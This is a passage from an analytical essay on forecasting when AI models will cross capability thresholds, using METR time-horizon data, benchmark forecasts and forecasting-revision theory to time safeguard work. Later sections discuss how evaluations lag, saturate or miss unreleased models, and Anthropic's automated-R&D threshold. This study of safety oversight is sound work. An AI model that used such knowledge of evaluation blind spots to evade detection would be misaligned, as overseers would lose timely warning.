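This is weak evidence that error stays flat. The 95% interval for the effect of distance on the score runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of distance. The analysis does not give the unit, but if it is a day, the data are consistent with the score falling by as much as 0.7 over a year, which is as large as the average score. The log score also measures each forecast relative to the range the question allows. If the question writers set wider ranges for later dates, errors in points or months could grow while the score stayed the same. Finally, the 42 questions that had not resolved, and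 so could not be scored, include the longest ones.

The table collects the forecasts and their outcomes. A score forecast and its outcome are percentages on the named test.

| Test and design | Distance | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: paid forecasters, best MATH score, June 2022 | about 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Same contest, MATH, June 2023 | about 22 months | 21% | 69.6% |
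| Same contest, MATH, June 2025 | about 46 months | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| Same contest, MMLU, June 2022 | about 10 months | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Metaculus crowd, MATH, June 2023 | a year or less | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Karger and colleagues' tournament: AI experts, MATH in 2024 | about 2 years | 80% | up to 94.8% |
| Pimpale and colleagues: backtest of six methods on 38 models | some only 2 months | scores on six tests | typical error of 8 to 20 points |
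| Pimpale and colleagues: extrapolation to January 2026 | 11 months | SWE-bench Verified 87%, Cybench 66% | 81%, 82% |
| Epoch AI: survey medians for the end of 2025 | about a year | SWE-bench Verified 88%, Cybench 62%, OSWorld 60%, FrontierMath 40% | 81%, 82%, 72.6%, 40.7% |
| *AI and Biological Risk*: trend in METR's 50% time horizon | about 8 months | 8 hours in April 2026 | about 16 hours in May 2026 |
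| Forecasting Research Institute panel: best 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3 h 06 min by 8 May |
| Prieto: 69 resolved Metaculus questions | under 1 year to about 2 years | probability distributions | scores no worse at the longer distance |

Only the MATH rows follow one set of forecasters across several dates, and in those rows error grows with distance. In the other rows, a forecast one year out can be almost exact or 20 points wrong, depending on the test. That variation is large enough to hide a moderate effect of distance in a sample this small.

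### Errors that fall on one side

Eight of the twelve rows contain at least one forecast that was too low or too slow, and the largest errors are all in that direction. A planner has to treat errors that fall mostly on one side differently from errors that fall evenly on both. *Bias* is the average error, counting its direction, and *spread* is how much individual errors vary around that average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the spread.

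In Epoch AI's four results, the outcomes differed from the forecasts by −7, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points, so they were on average 6.6 points higher than forecast. The typical error was 12.3 points, and adding 6.6 to every forecast would have cut it to 10.4. But with only four forecasts, the average difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true bias could easily be zero. I would not shift a forecast on that evidence alone.

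The distinction between average error and spread matters more for dates. Suppose past thresholds arrived on average 6 months before the forecast date, with a spread of 5 months, and a new forecast gives month 36. Two planners each accept a 10% chance that the threshold arrives before the safeguard is ready. The first moves the forecast to month 30 and then allows for the spread, which gives a deadline of about month 23.6. The second keeps month 36 and treats the whole error as spread, which gives a typical error of 7.8 months and a deadline of month 26. This margin is wider than the first planner's, but the true chance of a miss is about 21%, twice the accepted level.

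Shifting the forecast only helps if the bias lasts and the planner knows its direction. Prieto found no bias when he pooled all the questions, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A planner who relied on the pooled result would not correct a benchmark forecast that was too low.

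The bias can also depend on who is forecasting. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect", which fits the MATH results. Public predictions by people with strong views err the other way. Most of those collected in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated progress, though its author admits that the selection is uneven. One person put a 60% chance on a model from OpenAI's o-series solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

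Forecasters also learn from their errors. After the surprise of 2022, the Metaculus crowd's 2023 forecast for the MATH benchmark was too high. Adjusting it upward to correct for the errors in the 2021 forecasts would have made it worse.

### When the benchmark forecast is right and the real work lags

The strongest argument that forecasts now overestimate the pace of progress is based on how models perform outside tests. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Google's models completed tasks of about nine minutes. OpenAI's models completed tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam raised the figure to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

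The extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. It came from the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's general capability index correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied, so the gap was widening.

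A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the benchmark at four months per doubling, it would be about 20 months behind. Much of that gap may come from how the two sides measure a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of about three to four times, or seven to eight months at the same rate. But ten is an upper estimate, and a fixed correction can't explain a gap that keeps growing.

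The growth of the gap is the stronger part of Naam's argument, but it rests on a few months of data from one company, which changed its method between its two releases. Staff may also hand over harder or vaguer work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the models were getting better at the same tasks. Naam adjusts for some of this, but the adjustment is his own estimate.

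In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus argued against extending METR's chart. He objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software development. He added that Anthropic's Mythos model was close to the earlier trend on Epoch AI's broader index, and that few exponential processes continue indefinitely. He is surely right about the last point, but it doesn't show when growth will slow.

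Naam's comparison contains two errors that a planner should treat separately. One is the error in forecasting a benchmark, and recent forecasts of METR's time horizon have been somewhat too slow. The other is the gap between the benchmark and the ability it is meant to measure. If a developer's rule takes effect when a model passes a test, only the first error matters, and the safeguard has to be ready by then even if real use lags behind. If the rule takes effect when a model gives attackers real help, the lag may give the developer extra time. But Naam found the lag in AI research, so a planner who relies on it needs evidence from attacks or realistic trials.

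### Beyond three years

Only one row of the table covers forecasts made more than three years ahead. Prieto's tournament had longer-range questions, but they were still unresolved when he analysed it, and Karger and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 won't resolve for years. Long-range results are even scarcer because models reach the maximum score on benchmarks, as they nearly had on MATH by 2025.

The worked error curve, which uses invented inputs, gives a typical timing error of about 17 months at a distance of 46 months. The MATH milestone arrived 35 months earlier than forecast, an error of about two standard deviations. The curve is skewed, so it treats large errors in this direction as rarer than equally large delays. We can't tell from one such miss whether the curve is too narrow or the forecasters were unlucky.

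The missing evidence on how error grows with distance matters most to a planner who fixes a start date for safeguard work early. Suppose forecasts made 12 months ahead have a typical timing error of 6 months. If error grows with the square root of distance, a 36-month forecast has an error of about 10 months. If it grows in proportion to distance, the error is 18 months, and if the trend itself drifts, it is about 31 months. The resolved forecasts don't rule out any of the three.

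## How repeated re-forecasting works

A planner who forecasts again every few months depends less on that missing evidence, because the 36-month forecast is needed only until a newer one replaces it. In this *rolling re-forecast*, each forecast predicts the same event, using whatever evidence has come in since the last one. In July 2022, for example, Steinhardt re-forecast the June 2023 MATH score, which Hypermind's forecasters had first predicted in August 2021.

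In a fixed-distance series, the forecaster always predicts the same length of time ahead, so the target changes with each forecast. For example, they might predict in January the score for the following January, and in February the score for the following February. A different number in February doesn't mean they have changed their mind. This series measures how accurate 12-month forecasts usually are, but a planner with one safeguard to time needs repeated forecasts of one event. The names are easy to confuse because *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, an economics paper about successive forecasts of the same event, calls its method "fixed horizon".

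### One cycle

In the running example, the threshold is forecast to arrive in 36 months, the safeguard takes 12 months to build, and the error curve gives a typical error of 14.4 months. Suppose the planner accepts a 20% chance of a miss, a high figure chosen to leave some room to wait. If errors are bell-shaped, the safeguard has to be ready 0.84 typical errors, or about 12 months, before the forecast arrival. That means finishing by about month 24 and starting work by about month 12.

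In month 12 the planner tests the best model again. The planner then recalculates the slope from the last 24 months of scores, divides the remaining points by the new slope to get a new arrival date, reads the typical error for the new distance off the curve, and subtracts the margin and the 12 months of work. The result depends on the score:

| Score in month 12 | New slope (points a month) | Forecast arrival | Typical error | Latest safe start |
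|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1.75 | month 43 | 14.5 months | month 19 |
| 52, as forecast | 2.00 | month 36 | 10.6 months | month 15 |
| 58 | 2.25 | month 31 | 7.9 months | month 12 |

If the score is 52, as expected, the latest safe start still moves three months later, because the forecast is now 24 months out instead of 36, so the margin is smaller. If the score is 58, the planner has to start at once.

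If the score is 46, the typical error is as large as it was a year earlier, because the arrival is further off than it seemed and each remaining point takes longer to gain at the lower slope. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI research will be automated, gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. It replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average but "could easily go up", most likely if progress turned out slower and spread the forecast over more years.

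### What good revisions look like

If the three scores are equally likely, the average of the three new arrival dates is about month 36.5, close to the original forecast of month 36. A good forecaster's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they might make next, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next quarter already has a reason to name an earlier date now. The rule applies exactly to probabilities and average arrival dates, but a median can drift a little when the distribution is skewed.

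The latest safe start doesn't follow this rule. In the table it moves from month 12 to an average of about month 15, because the margin shrinks as the forecast improves. A planner can expect this drift, and it doesn't mean the forecast is flawed.

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned the rule into a test that needs only the forecasts. If each forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones, a revision should be uncorrelated with past revisions. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. Upward revisions tended to follow upward ones, which suggests that the forecasters absorbed news too slowly.

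Slow updating can delay the start of safeguard work by months. Suppose news in month 3 justifies moving a capability's forecast arrival from month 36 to month 28, but the forecaster closes only a quarter of the remaining gap at each quarterly update. The forecasts made in months 3, 6, 9 and 12 are then 34, 32.5, 31.4 and 30.5. A planner who needs 12 months for the work and wants a 6-month margin should start in month 10, but on these forecasts would start halfway through month 12. Each revision is three quarters the size of the one before, so anyone who spots the pattern can work out from the first revision of 2 months that revisions totaling another 6 months will follow.

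This pattern is hard to detect in practice. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would share a direction one time in eight. A single threshold produces only a handful of revisions, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers pooling revisions across several events. Pooling helps less with AI thresholds, because one strong model can move the forecasts for all of them on the same day.

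Forecasters can also revise their forecasts too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. They prove that for a rational forecaster, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

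In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. By contrast, a forecaster whose probability of arrival by month 30 goes from 30% to 50% and back twice in a year has a movement of 0.16 but is as uncertain as before. One such year could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this repeatedly is reacting to noise.

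Augenblick and Rabin extend the result to forecasts of a quantity, such as a date. The expected squared revision equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecast. In the running example, the typical error falls from 14.4 months to 10.6 over the first year, so the planner should expect the forecast arrival date to move earlier or later by about √(14.4² − 10.6²), or 9.7 months. In the first quarter alone, it typically moves by about 5 months. If the date moves by only a few weeks each quarter, the forecaster is either updating too slowly or overstating the uncertainty.

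### Telling news from noise

Both faults are common. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, the opposite of what Nordhaus found. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a way to reconcile such results in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If a planner following AI news does the same, they will move the date too much after each minor release and too little after a result like Minerva's.

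The remedy is to decide how much weight to give a measurement before seeing whether it is above or below the forecast. Suppose the forecast put the best model's time horizon at 4 hours and METR measures 8. If the forecast and the measurement are equally uncertain, the best estimate is halfway between them on a doubling scale, at about 5 hours 40 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the arrival date then moves about two months earlier, whereas accepting the measurement outright would move it more than four.

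This looks like the slow updating that Nordhaus found, since the forecaster moves only part of the way, but later revisions can distinguish the two. If the weight on new evidence is right, the next revision is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it. If revisions keep going the same way, the weight was too small, and if they tend to reverse, it was too large.

When METR moved its tests to new software, it re-ran the same tasks on the same models, and the results show roughly how large the noise is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon came out at 164 minutes instead of 122, and o3's at 78 instead of 94 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The difference for Sonnet is 0.4 doublings, or about eight weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. A shift of that size in one model's score is a poor reason to move a start date.

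### When models will complete month-long tasks

METR's time-horizon chart is the best public data series for showing how to re-forecast a date. The event to forecast is the first model with a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days from models released since 2023 and 89 days from those released since 2024.

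The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of 167 hours divided by the current time horizon. From 60 minutes, it is log₂(167), or 7.4. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting forward from the model's release gives the arrival date:

| Model and release | 50% time horizon | Doublings left | At 207 days | At 131 days | At 89 days | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
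| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 7.4 | May 2029 | October 2027 | December 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 5.0 | September 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 | 19 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.1 | November 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 | 8 months |

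The first two rows use METR's January 2026 figures. The third uses a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The fourth is rougher still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that Astra handles tasks of about a work week on that chart, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. The row takes a work week as 40 hours.

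The slowest and fastest estimated doubling times differ by 118 days, so their forecasts differ by 118 days for every doubling still to come. As models complete those doublings, the gap shrinks from 29 months to 8. Waiting therefore gives a planner a narrower range of forecast dates, even if the planner learns nothing about which rate is right.

A forecaster who kept the 207-day doubling time would have moved the forecast date about 7 months earlier in the table's second row, 5 or 6 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Three large revisions in the same direction suggest that the rate is wrong. With an 89-day doubling time, the date would have moved later, then earlier, then later again, by a month or two each time. The time horizon actually doubled about every 104 days between the first row and the last.

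Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to reach the same 167-hour milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Three of the four dates in the 207-day column fall inside that range or just before it, but every date in the other two columns is at least eight months before it starts. The paper did contain signs of a faster trend, since its best model, o3, was well above the long-run line and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. At that rate, a forecast starting from 60 minutes reaches the milestone in January 2028.

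Forecasters had reasons to keep the slower trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the faster trend "pretty speculative" at the time because it rested on only six data points. Its author also expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. Still, a forecaster could reasonably have given the faster trend some weight, which would have moved the central date earlier and widened the range on the early side. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that future changes in the trend would affect the extrapolation.

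Some of the revisions came from re-measurement instead of new models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a human eight hours or more. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the two fits use slightly different sets of models. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, the forecast date for reaching 167 hours moved from March 2028 to September 2027, mostly because the same models were tested on different tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new trend measures something slightly different.

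In March 2026 METR made a correction in the other direction, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Lowering Claude Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% would add about a third of a doubling to the growth still needed, and move the date in its table row later by one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. The trend would also become slightly less steep, which would delay the date further.

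The measurements are also uncertain. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, the low end puts the arrival in January 2028 and the high end in April 2027. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Errors of this kind tend to shift all models' results together, because an unusually easy set of tasks makes every model look better. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's time horizon. If every model's time horizon shifts together, a planner should be wary of concluding that the pace of progress has changed.

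### Two other series of revisions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised that to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the 4.7-month trend. For a threshold three doublings away, the revision alone cut the remaining time from 24 months to 14. A planner with 12 months of work to do would have gone from a year of slack to two months. Two surprises in the same direction are too few to show that the institute updates slowly, but they are a reason to give more weight to a further speed-up.

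The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change came partly from new models and METR's re-measured trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

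Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, citing Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, out of a total change of about a year and a half. So perhaps a third of the revision reflects a new view of what the milestone requires, not faster progress. A planner whose threshold comes from a developer's written rule should ignore that third.

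In August 2026 the project reported dates that were only slightly earlier. It had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue, and the forecasters were surprised that both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method. They became somewhat more confident, though they conceded that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They also clarified that their forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, a change that affects comparisons between the August dates and earlier ones.

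The latest update came less than three months later, on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from the automated coder, so the new date doesn't extend the earlier series.

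The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

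They updated their forecast by keeping only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the futures the first filter had kept. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. That spread is wide for forecasts based largely on the same report. A filter that keeps under 4% of the futures also relies on the part of the model supported by the fewest past observations. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

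In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that many forecasters were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He also worried that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

His complaint is hard to test, because outsiders can't see how strong the new evidence is. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The forecasters were late if the companies' own statements were already reliable, but most of the November revision was a fair response to news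 if those statements became credible only after four METR researchers had worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. A planner outside the company can reasonably move part of the way towards the revised forecast and wait for evidence that others can check.

### How often to re-forecast

Most of the evidence comes from a few models a year. METR's January data include 11 models that set a record at release, from the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about one every three months. A single release can also provide more evidence than months without one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for 2026 that a METR researcher made when the best time horizon was about five hours. The past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by early February, completing more than half of the doublings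 that trend implied for the year.

Re-forecasting every month therefore adds little and can add noise. In the running example, suppose the score is 52 in month 12 and no model beats it for three months. A planner who refits in month 15 gets a slope of 1.75 and an arrival in month 42, six months later than before. If a new model scores 60 in month 16, the forecast returns to month 36. The six-month shift appeared only because the planner measured just before a release instead of just after one.

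METR's method avoids this by fitting the trend to the models' release dates, so a month without a release adds no data. But a real slowdown then doesn't show up in the trend until the next record. A planner can look for one sooner by tracking the time since the last record. If records came at random, once every three months on average, a gap of at least six months would follow a given record about 14% of the time, and a gap of at least nine months about 5%. A six-month gap is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and a nine-month gap is a good reason to reconsider the slope.

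A sensible schedule is to re-forecast after every record-setting model, with a fixed quarterly date as a fallback. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but its second came in mid-August and METR's report prompted the third. Outside measurements can also lag behind a release, as when METR published its chart update 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. A developer can shorten that delay by testing its own models before release.

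The schedule also limits how long a planner can put off the decision. In the on-trend case, the latest safe start is month 15. If the next re-forecast is due in month 18, the planner has to decide in month 12, because by month 18 the latest safe start will have passed.

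## Whether the error shrinks as the threshold nears

Re-forecasting is only worthwhile if later forecasts are better than earlier ones. In the running example they are, because scores rise along a trend and the typical error falls as the threshold nears. But if a capability depends on a discovery that could come in any month, the forecaster is just as uncertain after waiting a year. If the test or the definition changes in the meantime, the forecast date can move later. Even on a steady trend, the error eventually stops shrinking because nobody knows exactly how capable today's models are.

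### Trends and breakthroughs

If progress follows a trend, the projected time remaining should fall by about a month for every month that passes. METR's time-horizon chart roughly fits this pattern. At a doubling time of 131 days, the first model to complete month-long tasks was 32 months away as of February 2025 and 8 months away as of September 2026. The projected time remaining fell by 24 months over those 19 months because models improved faster than the assumed rate.

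Now suppose the threshold requires a new training method that researchers could find at any time, with the same chance every month. If the average wait is *M* months, the chance that they find it within the next *t* months is

1 − e^(−*t*/*M*).

With an average wait of 36 months, the chance of a discovery in the next 12 months is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%. If the year passes without one, the chance for the following year is again 28%. Until the discovery happens, the median remaining wait stays at 25 months and the standard deviation of the arrival date stays at 36 months. Patton and Timmermann's rule that good forecasts of an event get no worse on average as it nears still holds. But the average improves only because in 28% of cases the discovery has happened by the end of the year and nothing is left to forecast. In the other 72%, the forecaster has learned nothing about how much longer the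 wait will be.

In this case, a planner who keeps re-forecasting may never start the safeguard work. Suppose the planner will start the 12-month job once the median remaining time falls to 18 months. The median stays at 25 months, so the job never starts, although the capability has a better than one-in-four chance of arriving in any year. If the planner starts today, there is a 28% chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready. Waiting six months raises that to 39%. Because the planner faces the same choice with the same information each month, work that will be worth starting next year is worth starting now, unless it will be cheaper or better designed by then.

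The MATH benchmark looked like this to an outside forecaster in the months before the Minerva result.

In practice nobody knows the monthly chance of a discovery, so waiting does provide information, but a wait without a discovery can move the forecast date later. Suppose a forecaster thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 18 months or 72. The median wait is then about 23 months. After a year without a discovery, the slower rate has become more probable (62%, up from 50%), because the faster rate was more likely to have produced one by then. The median remaining wait rises to about 28 months, so the forecast date is now 17 months later than it was at the start, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

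### A date that recedes

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. In August 2025 the median forecast was about 20 months away, in spring 2027. It was later about 24 months away, and in late July 2026 it was about 25 months away, in August 2028. The forecast date moved about 16 months later in 11 months, but over the same period the month-long-task milestone on METR's chart came closer.

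A change in what is being forecast could explain this. The question requires one system that can pass a demanding Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the maths section of the SAT, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Developers have little commercial reason to test a single system on that combination, and the Turing test was modelled on a contest that no longer runs. A forecaster may therefore believe that models are close to having the abilities but expect a long wait before anyone demonstrates them all in the required form. The forecast then comes to depend partly on whether anyone runs the test and how strictly the judges interpret the rules.

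The medians alone can't confirm that explanation. The forecaster with two candidate rates raised their estimate of the remaining time by 5 months in a year, about the same as the Metaculus crowd, without changing the definition. The people forecasting also change over time. The series does show that the forecast time remaining before a famous threshold can grow for most of a year during rapid progress on other measures. A planner waiting until 18 months remained would have expected to start in two months as of August 2025, and in seven months as of July 2026.

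Changing the definition can also move a forecast date closer, as when Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. A planner can guard against shifts in either direction by writing down, at the first forecast, which test and passing mark count as arrival, and by reporting any later change to them separately.

### Where the error floor comes from

The worked error curve included a floor of 2 months, an invented figure for the error that remains when the threshold is very near. Test noise is one source of this error. If the best model's measured score can be off by 4 points and scores rise 2 points a month, the forecast date can be off by 2 months. This error is the same whether the threshold is 30 months away or one.

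The floor hardly matters to a distant forecast but dominates a near one. This table recalculates the running example with different floors, with all figures in months:

| Remaining time | Typical error, no floor | Floor of 2 | Floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With a floor of 4 months, waiting from 6 months to 3 halves the remaining time but cuts the error by only 15%.

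Tests can also run out of hard tasks when planners need them most. In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. A lower bound on the time horizon gives only the latest plausible date for reaching month-long tasks. At 16 hours, the model was 3.4 doublings short of them, or about 15 months at 131 days per doubling. A true time horizon of 32 hours would cut that to 10 months, and 64 hours to 6 months. In June METR obtained three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Averaging them would help if they differed by chance, but all three methods may be wrong in the same direction. METR later extended its chart past 16 hours, but in November Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as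 "getting harder to measure".

The newest forecast can be worse than an older one if measurement gets worse faster than the distance to the threshold shrinks. Suppose the floor is 2 months when the threshold is 6 months away, and rises to 5 months when it is 3 months away because the test has saturated. The typical error then rises from 4.6 to 5.7 months. In that case, a sensible forecaster would give the new score little weight and keep extrapolating from the last scores from before the test saturated.

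Unreleased models are another source of error for forecasters outside the developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training that model in July and two more by October. Outsiders who forecast from released models are therefore using old scores. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, their forecasts of when the company will reach a threshold will be three months late. This is a bias, so the planner should move the forecast date three months earlier instead of widening the spread.

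Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a theoretical model of such delays in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), simulating how evaluators track danger over time. They found that testing can give a biased estimate of how dangerous models are or detect a threshold long after models cross it. They attribute these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities grow and competition between developers. Because the results are simulated, they can't show how long the lag is for any real test.

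In the running example, suppose evaluators have a reliable test at a score of 90, the next one is at 110, and the threshold is 100. If the score rises 2 points a month, they can't confirm the crossing until 5 months after it happens. Running the tests only every 6 months adds 3 months on average and up to 6, so the average lag is 8 months. Adding a test at 100 would cut that to 3 months, while testing twice as often would cut it only to 6.5.

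### Two years of progress in one

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress, and its history in 2026 shows the noise, the secrecy and the disputes over meaning together. Anthropic set it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with security and monitoring goals. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

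When a threshold is set on the rate of progress, it takes a long time to detect that it has been crossed. In the running example, suppose the average monthly gain doubles from 2 points to 4, while monthly surprises stay at 3 points. After *n* months the average gain has a standard error of 3/√*n*, so it takes 9 months before the increase is twice as large as the standard error. That assumes the forecaster knows the old rate exactly. If they estimated it from 24 months of data, it takes about 14 months. By then scores have risen by 56 points, compared with 28 at the old rate.

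Anthropic's February risk report concluded that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion in May and agreed with it, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence that emerged in the roughly three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

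In its August risk report, which covered the months up to mid-July, Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Its best task-based tests had already saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

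Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they had not. Scripps News quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

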